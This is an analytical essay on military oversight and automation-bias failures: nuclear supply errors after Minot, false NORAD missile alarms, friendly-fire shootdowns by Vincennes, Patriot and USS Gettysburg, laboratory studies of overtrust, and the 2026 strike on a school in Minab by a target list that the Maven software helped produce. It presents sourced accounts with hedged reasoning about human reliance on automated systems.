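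Donald concluded that the immediate cause was the "sole reliance" on ordinary supply procedures, which people then failed to follow. The supply system handled huge quantities of mostly cheap goods and tolerated some errors. Until the 1990s the Air Force managed nuclear parts separately, through a centre in San Antonio with its own warehouses and tracking system. The government closed that centre after a 1995 review of military bases. The Air Force then moved about 12,000 nuclear-related items into the general supply system, without properly assessing the risk, according to Schlesinger's panel. After the move, staff had no second record to check labels against.

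Responsibility for the missiles had become just as scattered. When Donald asked who was in charge of keeping the Minuteman III in working order, those who might have been responsible disagreed, and official documents contradicted each other. Space Command had cut the main engineering support contract by a fifth in 2006 without a detailed review of the risks. Only half of the 22 commanders and deputy commanders in the relevant organisations had a background in missiles. Donald's team also saw few officers on the floor where enlisted crews took nuclear components apart and put them together.

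The inspections found many faults, but units corrected each one separately, and nobody asked what they revealed together about the unit. At the missile bases, quality inspectors could deal with even a major problem by retraining the person on the spot, with no written review of why it had happened.

Donald thought that serious failures become more likely in direct proportion to the number of small faults left uncorrected, and cited the inquiries into the two space shuttle disasters. I doubt the relationship is so exact, because some small faults are harmless and, in this case, one unopened container was enough for a serious failure. But a headquarters that never looks at the pattern of small faults cannot tell which ones are dangerous.

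The response to Minot followed the same pattern. By early 2008 a committee of Air Force generals was tracking about 130 corrective actions, but it had no visible way to judge whether the nuclear force as a whole was improving. Two of the organisations at Hill that looked after the missiles had received no report on the Minot flight until Donald's team asked what they had done about it. The headquarters over the missile bases had briefed its units on the basic facts but had not required them to check themselves for similar weaknesses.

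Donald saw a "common origin" for the flight and the shipment in eroding standards and poor oversight by Air Force leaders. Gates agreed, saying in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing with Secretary Gates from the Pentagon* (2008) that the second incident had convinced him of serious systemic problems. He also complained that the Air Force had not started a thorough investigation until he intervened. Donald's explanation is persuasive about oversight, but part of the failure happened outside the Air Force. The Defense Logistics Agency ran the depot where nobody opened the containers, and it let the discrepancy report sit.

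The shipment also shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge a nuclear force. The Defense Science Board had visited missile bases in late 2007 and found that the missile force "remained tightly focused" on its mission. A few months later, Donald found poor storage and shipping practices at all three missile bases. Both findings could be right, since a crew can be very good at keeping missiles ready to launch while supply clerks mislabel spare parts. A force can therefore look healthy to visitors who examine only its main job.

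### Schlesinger's verdict, and the Navy

In its first report, Schlesinger's panel found a dramatic and unacceptable decline in the Air Force's commitment to the nuclear mission. It thought the central problem was that no senior leader "owns" that mission. Nobody was responsible for defending its budget, staff or standards against the demands of current wars. The panel recommended putting all the bombers and land-based missiles under one command again.

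The panel also met senior officers who did not know what was happening below them, or did not want to say. Commanders said they were shocked to learn that people had ignored technical orders. This surprised the panel, because the commanders' own staffs and inspectors were supposed to check compliance regularly. Some officers still denied any systemic problem. While the panel was at work, its members learned from the press about a recent case of mishandled missile code components that no Air Force leader had mentioned to them.

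The second report, in December 2008, found the same inattention well beyond the Air Force. The panel said that responsibility for nuclear weapons was scattered around the defense secretary's office, where the people who remained lacked expertise, and that the Joint Staff contributed very little. It also said that Strategic Command had too many missions to concentrate on its nuclear one. Some of the panel's complaints were about policy more than safe handling, such as its wish to keep nuclear weapons that the services wanted to retire, but the findings about oversight don't depend on that view.

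The Navy did better. The panel found that it had maintained its commitment to the nuclear mission, although with some "fraying around the edges". Inspectors were not adequately testing the aircraft that relay orders to submarines, for example, and fewer admirals would understand nuclear weapons in future.

The Navy had cut senior attention too. The Defense Science Board found that the Navy's Pentagon staff had declined much as the Air Force's had. But the Navy had kept one organisation, Strategic Systems Programs, which had looked after its submarine-launched missiles with little change since 1957, and an admiral still ran it. This suggests that having a lasting organisation that works closely with the weapons matters more than the number of generals in Washington who think about them.

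The Navy also had an easier task in some ways. Its ballistic-missile submarine crews had no equivalent of the B-52 bombing missions in Iraq and Afghanistan to distract them. The Navy had faced less scrutiny, too. Donald, himself an admiral, collected some information on how it controlled its nuclear components, but an in-depth review was outside the scope of his investigation.

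## How operators go wrong when they rely on automated warning and air-defence systems

Crews in missile-warning centres and air-defence units rely on computers that combine signals from radars, satellites and other units into one picture of the sky. Unlike the crews at Minot, who trusted a whiteboard but could have inspected the missiles with a flashlight, they can't check a distant missile in person.

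Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into omission errors, in which the operator misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, in which the operator follows the machine despite contradictory evidence.

In air defence, a mistaken shot tends to develop in four steps:

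1. Software classifies a radar track, for example as a cruise missile, using rules and settings that people chose long before.
2. The operator sees the label and has seconds to act on it.
3. Contrary evidence arrives, and the operator explains it away or never reads it.
4. Nobody else objects, because commanders have not trained the crew to recognise a wrong label or made clear that they may doubt it.

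Only the third step depends mainly on the operator's own judgement. Engineers and commanders have settled most of the rest before the operator starts work.

### False missile attacks at NORAD, 1979 and 1980

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters, watches for missile attacks from a command post inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. In 1980 it sent its analysis to Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon's command centre and a backup centre in Maryland. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's rocket motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile. The two kinds of sensor relied on different physics, so the same natural event was unlikely to cause a false alarm in both.

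Duty officers in the US missile warning system routinely had to evaluate ambiguous signals. Hart and Goldwater, two senators who investigated for the Armed Services Committee, counted the telephone conferences officers held to do this in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). Officers held 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 (about four a day) and 2,159 in the first half of 1980 (about twelve a day). They held another 147 of these conferences over the same eighteen months because a detection might have threatened North America. They moved up to a "threat assessment conference", which brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, only four times. They had never called the third and highest level of conference, which would include the President.

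One of the four incidents occurred on 9 November 1979, when NORAD's computers showed a mass missile raid. Somebody had accidentally fed simulated data into the live system. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, a technician had loaded a training tape of a large Soviet attack. Some officers were sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm. Staff at the radar sites also told the warning centre that they saw no missiles. NORAD's review board needed about four months of tests and analysis to establish the cause, according to its report, which is available from the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents.

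The next serious case began at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty officers called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The duty controller nevertheless sent the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based Soviet missiles. Later, the Pentagon's display also showed submarine-launched missiles.

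Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, for three reasons:

- The satellites and radars had detected nothing.
- The numbers did not follow the sequence that a real attack would produce.
- Different command posts were seeing different attacks.

The cause was a faulty chip in the equipment that turned NORAD's analysis into messages. To test the lines constantly, NORAD sent the other command posts a continuous message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff could not see this because they had no display of what their system was sending. Three days later, they ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault. The fault recurred, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

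The officers could check the warning because Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received data directly from the satellites and from the radars watching for submarine-launched missiles, as well as through NORAD. The faulty chip affected only the data that came through NORAD, so the direct data was an independent source. The schedules at Minot were not independent of one another, because they all copied the same mistake.

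The 1979 alarm was arguably harder to recognise as false, because a tape that simulates an attack is likely to show a plausible sequence. The officers could not count on the data looking absurd and had to rely on the sensors.

The rules also allowed the officers to respond before they were certain. At the time, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command was supposed to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. The senators defended this as prudent because aircraft on the ground might have only minutes to escape, and the crews could switch their engines off again. Launching a nuclear attack required many more steps by senior people, but an air-defence crew often has only one important step to take and cannot undo it.

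Even reversible steps could lead to further ones. On 3 June the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But such a conference also set off preparations, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* reports that in Washington the aircraft meant to serve as an emergency command post taxied into position for take-off. A memorandum to President Carter also mentions a third false alert in May or June 1980, but the details of that alert remain classified.

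Officials disagreed about how dangerous these events had been. The senators wrote that "in no way" had the United States been close to unleashing nuclear war, but GAO testified in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements can be right if starting the bombers' engines counts as a reaction. The evidence better supports the senators on the narrower question of nuclear war, at least for June 1980, because nobody in the command posts believed the data for long.

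GAO was more critical of the people who had bought the computers. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* reported that the Air Force began the upgrade in 1968, managed it poorly, and tried to adapt inadequate machines to the job. The Air Force accepted the system in September 1979, although GAO had already pointed out its deficiencies, and the simulated raid appeared two months later. The senators put more of the blame on federal purchasing rules, which they said made obsolescence inevitable, but GAO found that the purchasing law had nothing to do with the computer's problems.

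After June 1980, NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer looked like an attack, and installed a display of its outgoing messages. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. NORAD also switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software, and the command centres kept voice lines open to identify false displays quickly, according to a declassified paper from the National Security Archive. The repairs and related improvements cost more than $16 million, compared with 46 cents for the chip. In 1985 GAO reported that false events were still occurring.

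The senators also worried that the officers might not have recognised a real attack in time if one had followed the false data. Even after the officers had decided that the data were false, there was some confusion while they looked for the source. Training people to doubt a display can delay their response to a real attack, and that delay is most dangerous for crews with the least time to respond.

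### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The cruiser had Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles to them. The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and fired on the airliner about seven minutes after it took off.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, compared the USS Vincennes's recorded data with the crew's testimony in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. Members of the crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter, and some reported it was descending towards the ship.

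The belief that the airliner was an F-14 probably began with a mistake over identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that sends a radio query to an aircraft and reads its coded reply. An operator reported a code associated with Iranian military aircraft. Fogarty thought the operator had probably left his equipment set on the airfield at Bandar Abbas after the airliner moved away, and had picked up a military aircraft there. Once people heard "F-14", they seem to have interpreted later information to fit. The flight had also left 27 minutes late, which made it harder to match with the airline timetable on the ship.

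Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress, fixation on the task and an unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. Vincennes is therefore an awkward example of automation bias, although people often cite it as one, because the system had the correct altitude and a crew that trusted it more would probably have held fire. The equipment still made the error easier to make, because the ship's large screens did not show altitude. An operator had to read it on a smaller display and compare successive numbers to tell whether an aircraft was climbing.

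Earlier guidance and warnings had also led the crew to expect an attack. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had hit the US frigate Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The Navy afterwards stressed that captains in the Gulf had a duty to defend their ships and did not have to wait to be fired on. Intelligence reports had warned of F-14s at Bandar Abbas and of a possible attack around the 4 July holiday. These warnings were reasonable, but they gave the crew little help in recognising an airliner. David Carlson, who commanded a nearby frigate, later wrote that he had not considered the aircraft a threat.

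### Patriot and its own side, 2003

The Patriot friendly-fire deaths fit the usual idea of automation bias better. Patriot is a US Army ground-based system that can shoot down aircraft and missiles. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew. On 2 April, a US Navy F/A-18 pilot died after Patriot units mistook his aircraft for a ballistic missile. Between these two incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery whose radar was tracking him, but no one was hurt.

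The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the system's crew believed it was heading for them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they saw no friendly IFF reply from the aircraft.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) traces much of the Patriot crew's error in shooting down the Tornado to earlier choices. Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were broad because they covered many such missiles used around the world, not just the threat from Iraq. The crew had trained to recognise generic threats, with too little attention to false alarms. The battery was also operating alone while its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had less information about surrounding air traffic. The Tornado's IFF had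 probably failed too. The inquiry thought that if the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The Defense Science Board found in *Patriot System Performance* (2005) that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, in which people could not have kept up. But in Iraq, the coalition flew about 41,000 aircraft sorties while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, which is more than 4,000 friendly flights for each hostile missile.

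With a ratio like that, even an excellent classifier produces a worrying share of false alarms. Suppose that it mistakes only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile and catches every real missile. Over the campaign it would flag about four friendly aircraft along with the nine missiles:

4.1 ÷ (4.1 + 9) ≈ 0.31

If friendly aircraft far outnumber hostile ones, nearly a third of a system's alarms could be about friends even if it is 99.99% accurate on friendly aircraft. A crew told only the accuracy figure would be unlikely to guess this. How much they should trust an alarm depends on the mix of aircraft in the sky that week as well as on the machine, and an operator in an isolated battery knows little about that mix.

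John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for many years, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that Patriot crews had practised set drills more than judgement. He argued that adding a human to an automated system does little good unless that person has the skill to supervise it. His case is strong, because the crew that shot down the Tornado had a person in charge of firing.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

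Shortly before the Gettysburg shootdown, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compared Patriot with Aegis in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. They argued that the Navy's practice of leaving more judgement to the crew had advantages over the Army's reliance on automatic operation. The Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser, was the first of its class to complete a deep modernisation, which included its air defences, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*.

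In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, the Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The carrier's aircraft had just struck the Houthis, an Iran-backed armed movement in Yemen, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the crew expected. As two F/A-18 Super Hornets came in to land on the Truman, the Gettysburg fired a missile at each of them. The first crew ejected just before the missile hit their aircraft. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other aircraft.

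USS Gettysburg's displays had tagged the two F/A-18 Super Hornets as "unknown" instead of "friendly", according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation. Two systems should have prevented this. Link 16, a radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had gone down for about three hours that evening and had been getting worse for weeks. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had also failed repeatedly. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes watchstanders describing stale IFF signals and replies that did not match other tracking data. A second-hand account in Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* puts the average at 11 breakdowns a day, but that figure needs better support.

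Other sources of information were weak too. The ship had reduced its main radar's coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. A radar aircraft overhead was having equipment trouble.

People on the Gettysburg thought all the friendly aircraft had already landed, and they mistook the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. The investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. According to TWZ, the watchstanders on duty did not know that IFF was down because information about the failures had not travelled properly up the chain of command.

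The absence of a friendly reply means very different things depending on whether the equipment works. As an illustration, suppose that one approaching contact in ten is hostile, that hostile missiles never give a friendly reply, and that friendly aircraft give one 98% of the time. If no reply comes, the chance that the contact is hostile is:

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 0.85

Now suppose that the equipment is faulty and picks up only half of the friendly replies:

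0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.18

The operator sees no IFF response whether the contact is a missile or a friendly aircraft affected by the fault. An operator who thinks IFF is working could reasonably conclude that the contact is probably a missile, while one who knows about the fault should conclude that it is probably a friend. The crew's belief that every friendly aircraft had landed would have made a missile seem even more likely.

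The crew lacked a fact about the machine that they needed to judge how far to trust it, so it may be too simple to say that they trusted it too much. But that does not excuse all of them. The investigation found "multiple data points" that should have identified the aircraft as friendly, according to The Washington Times (2025). It also criticised people throughout the chain of command for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology and for failing to voice concerns, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). It blamed the captain most, and called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent".

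**Earlier command decisions.** The Gettysburg was the strike group's air-defence commander, but it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had rejoined it days before. It took no part in planning that day's strike. The group's joint training sail had lasted only two days, and one official complained to investigators that they never had the chance to find out what did not work and try something else. The carrier's air wing prepared that day's air-defence briefing, which the air and missile defence commander had not fully approved and which did not reach every unit. When the strike group reassigned strike aircraft to defend against drones, the Gettysburg's captain was so surprised that he called his superiors.

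Commanders had also let the ship go into combat with faults they could have known about. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" from the state of the equipment and the group's proficiency. He thought an accurate assessment would have encouraged a more questioning attitude. A crew will struggle to allow for a weakness in its equipment that its superiors have not treated as serious.

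The Navy later discovered that the IFF software problem affected other types of ship. An officer told TWZ that the service had since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. The public summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) does not mention the faulty equipment, which is a large part of the explanation. It lists too little joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, a naval term for subordinates speaking up when they think a superior is wrong.

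The last opportunity came after the first launch, when someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes. The Gettysburg had fired both missiles within about a minute, so an order after two or three minutes would have been too late for either jet. It could still have reduced the danger to a third Super Hornet, which the ship had targeted but did not fire on.

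### Friendly fire in the 2026 Iran war

On 2 March 2026, local time, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack on Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification* relays a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 hit all three aircraft with three missiles. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that Kuwaiti air defences had fired by mistake, according to Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), which could suggest a ground-based battery like Patriot rather than a fighter.

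According to the Journal, Kuwaiti forces were on maximum alert and treated the F-15Es as hostile when they appeared on radar. This resembles Vincennes and Gettysburg, where crews under attack expected the next contact to be an enemy. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, counts the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses. The reports do not establish who declared the aircraft hostile, whether software contributed to the mistake, or what the pilot could see.

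A later case is even less certain. An American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, and a drone boat rescued its pilot. *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026) reports that another American fighter is believed to have shot it down, while *US F-16 likely shot down by Iranian missile near Hormuz* (i24NEWS, 2026) reports that an Iranian missile probably did. *Iran’s military blames friendly fire for US F-16 crash* (Arab News) reports that Iran's military blamed American friendly fire and that the Iranian news agency Mehr withdrew its claim that Iran had downed the jet. Central Command said it was still investigating. Neither incident can yet count as evidence for or against automation bias.

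### What experiments have measured

Experiments can measure how often operators defer to a machine when it is wrong, at least for the people who take part. Accident inquiries cannot provide that rate because they start from cases that ended badly.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports two experiments with a simulated drone. Participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its mark, and had to say whether it showed an enemy or a civilian and whether to fire. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, so its advice was worthless. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answer in most cases (about two thirds in the larger experiment), and their accuracy fell substantially as a result.

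The effect is large, but the task made people unusually easy to sway because they could check the robot's opinion only against a fading memory of the image. The experiments also did not include a human adviser for comparison, so some of the effect may be ordinary deference to a second opinion.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and gave some of them advice from a human or an AI that they could accept or reject. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves, and the confidence attached to the advice also affected whether they changed their answers. If the pattern holds for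 soldiers, a short introductory course on AI could make them more prone to automation bias, though the study did not test any course.

Older laboratory work is closer to what a crew does at a console. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulator, half of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, the students using it missed the problem about 41% of the time, while students without it missed about 3% of the same events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, about 65% of responses followed the recommendation, although the students knew the gauges were accurate.

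Professional training does not remove the problem. Mosier and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator and found that they missed roughly half of the events that the automation failed to report. Almost all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although other instruments showed that the engine was healthy. Many later remembered a further sign of fire that had not been there, much as Vincennes crew members reported a descent that the recordings did not show.

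Adding a second person may not help much either. *Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) found that pairs were as likely as people working alone to miss events the automated system didn't report and to follow its wrong advice. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but no less likely to miss unreported events. The two-person rule for nuclear weapons could have the same weakness wherever both people read the same display.

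Survey experiments tell us much less about trained crews. Respondents at home have no ship at risk and no captain present, and they have not spent months watching a particular system get things right. Crews should know their equipment's faults, which could make them more sceptical, but long experience of a reliable system could also make them less likely to check it. Surveys of the public cannot show which effect is stronger, or whether a junior sailor would contradict a captain who is about to fire. The failure to do so was one of the things that went wrong on the Gettysburg.

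A better test would put complete crews in the simulators that armed forces already have, introduce faults without telling them, and record whether they notice and whether anyone speaks up. The exercises would need to include many friendly aircraft and few enemies, because a crew that faces an attack in every drill learns to assume that the alarm is always right.

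## How an AI-assisted targeting process struck a school in Minab in 2026

The planners who put a school in Minab on a US target list had days to decide, whereas a Patriot crew may have only a minute to identify what is flying towards it. The school building had also stood in the same place for years. The planners' mistake was closer to the one at Minot, where crews relied on an incorrect record.

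On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school during morning lessons. The fullest account of the strike is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg News reconstruction that the Los Angeles Times carried in September. Bloomberg's reporters spoke to unnamed officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

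The Pentagon had not published that investigation by mid-October 2026, so almost everything known about the targeting process comes from unnamed officials. They were well placed to know, but they chose what to disclose, and some may have preferred to blame a contractor or a budget cut. The main official document, a report by the Pentagon's inspector general, covers a civilian-protection programme and does not examine the strike.

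### Who fired, and how many died

The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. President Trump told reporters on 7 March that Iran had carried it out, and in late June he said "I don't think it was us", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

Strong evidence points to US responsibility for the strike. The research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school, and Iranian state media showed Tomahawk fragments from the site, according to ProPublica's *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026). The United States is the only party to the war known to have these missiles. Within days, two unnamed US officials told Reuters that American forces were probably responsible (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). Bloomberg's sources said that some people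 in the Pentagon knew within hours.

There is no agreed death toll. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave at least 175 dead in March. Bloomberg reported nearly 200 dead in June, including an estimated 120 children, and more than 150 in September, including at least 123 children. The Iranian newspaper Kayhan's *پنتاگون در ساعات اول حمله میناب از نقش آمریکا آگاه بود* gives 168, about 120 of them pupils. The later counts of children are close to one another, which makes them more believable than any of the totals.

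The number of missiles is also disputed. Bloomberg's sources said two. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from before the September reconstruction, says three. It adds that the principal moved pupils to a prayer room after the first hit and that the second missile struck that room. A munitions consultant who studied images for Reuters thought the strikes on the school and the neighbouring base were simultaneous or nearly so. The interval matters because, if it was long, someone might have been able to stop the later missiles.

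### A label nobody corrected

The school building once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. That compound, next door to the school, was a lawful target. According to Just Security, between 2013 and 2016 the building was fenced off from the base, watchtowers were removed and three public entrances were opened. Commercial satellite images show that the separating walls were complete by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. The school also had a website.

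The Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains basic records on foreign military sites, still listed the building as part of the base. This comes from unnamed officials, but no one with access to the records has contradicted it.

At least one American analyst had noticed the change. *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), another Bloomberg story, published in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the analyst recorded it in 2019 in a digital tool not linked to the official target database. Intelligence staff reviewed the same building several times in later years, but nobody updated the database. The New York Times had reported earlier that the analyst told one other person and that targeting officials were using seven-year-old imagery.

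The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in changes by hand. In 2020 GAO wrote that it had "long-standing deficiencies" and could not meet current needs. The Pentagon is replacing it with a more automated system, MARS, but the change is years behind schedule. Both systems now run side by side. A non-public targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026 and Bloomberg reviewed, still treats MIDB as the authoritative source.

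Without this delay, MARS would have helped only if it had drawn on the tool that held the analyst's note, or if somebody had compared its record with newer images. Otherwise, the new database would have contained the same old label and led planners to the same building.

The doctrine also describes MIDB as the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists, which name places such as schools and hospitals that forces must not attack. If the database had not been updated to show that the building was now a school, the same outdated record would explain why it was available as a target and would probably have kept it off the no-strike list. Comparing the two lists would then have done little to catch the error, because both relied on that record. It is still unknown whether the school was on a no-strike list.

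Keeping such records current takes a lot of work. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, intelligence staff set out to update several thousand old targets, and updating even the critical ones took more than a year. In Syria, some targeting data in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, is one of the few critics to speak under his own name. He called targeting a moribund career field and said that in 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Both remarks seem fair, because the shortage helps explain why thousands of records were out of date, but a command about to bomb a building needs only that building's record to be correct.

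### A thousand targets in a day

US Central Command (Centcom) ran the attack. Bloomberg's sources said the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise targets. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's reporting, adds that planners had to assess and approve these targets within days because negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly before.

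On a list this long, even a very low error rate is dangerous. Suppose, as an illustration, that only one record in 1,000 is as wrong as the one for Minab. The chance that a list of 1,000 targets contains at least one such error is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A reviewer could examine hundreds of these records and find nothing wrong, even though the list probably includes a civilian building, so someone has to check each target separately.

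The rush made checking each target harder, though perhaps not impossible. In a hypothetical case, ten teams working round the clock for five days would have 72 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. That is too short for a thorough study of a site, but long enough to look at a recent satellite picture if one is readily available.

Once a command has a target list, its commander may order **target vetting**, in which officials check the intelligence behind each target. They look at disagreements about what a target is and at any new imagery, either of which could have exposed the mistake in Minab. Vetting is optional under military doctrine, but a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to omit it for the opening day of a war.

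Centcom vetted targets before the war, according to Bloomberg, but The Decoder's summary of the story says it remains unclear whether anyone started the formal optional vetting process. If Centcom did carry out full vetting, it failed to identify a school that had a soccer pitch and its own website.

According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three unnamed sources told CNN that alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform prompted users to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials repeatedly ignored these alerts for "expediency". The sources believed that this contributed directly to the strike.

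Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders traditionally all review a target. According to The New Indian Express, confidence in the site's military classification stayed high throughout their review. This was a common-cause failure, as at Minot. A lawyer who receives a file on a naval facility will consider whether the law permits an attack on a naval facility, and can do that well without finding out that the site is a school.

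### What people expected of Maven

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, is decision-support software, which sorts information or recommends actions but leaves the formal decision to a person. It combines more than 150 kinds of data into one picture for commanders. Bloomberg's sources said staff in past conflicts had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, and Maven cut much of this work to several minutes.

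The Minab site was still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility when it went into Maven with other potential targets, and it came out among those recommended for the first day. On this account, the software may have helped rank the school above other sites. But the site had been mislabelled years before the campaign, and no published evidence shows that an AI system found the building, classified it or chose to attack it. Admiral Brad Cooper, Centcom's commander, has said on the record that people made the final decisions on what to strike and when.

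Maven also included Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, and neither establishes that Claude was involved in the strike on the school.

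Officials have also given different accounts of how far AI was to blame. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably an ordinary human one. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. In September, officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this.

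Palantir disputes that its software was at fault. A spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. They added that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the contract.

These accounts are mostly compatible. The March accounts imply that people created the wrong label long before Maven existed, and the September account concerns why nobody removed it. Staff who believe that software is checking the age of their intelligence have less reason to check it themselves, which is the omission form of automation bias. Palantir's reply addresses whether Maven did what the contract required, but not whether anyone had explained to Centcom's staff what Maven did not check.

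The CNN account is harder to reconcile with the idea that users trusted the platform too much. If the platform did warn them, they ignored a correct warning, which is nearly the opposite. Two possible explanations, both guesses, are that the alerts came from software other than Maven, or that so many records were old that alerts appeared on a large share of the targets and users stopped reading them. The right fix depends on whether users received warnings, because a new warning would help people who never received one but would do little for people who had already learned to click past it.

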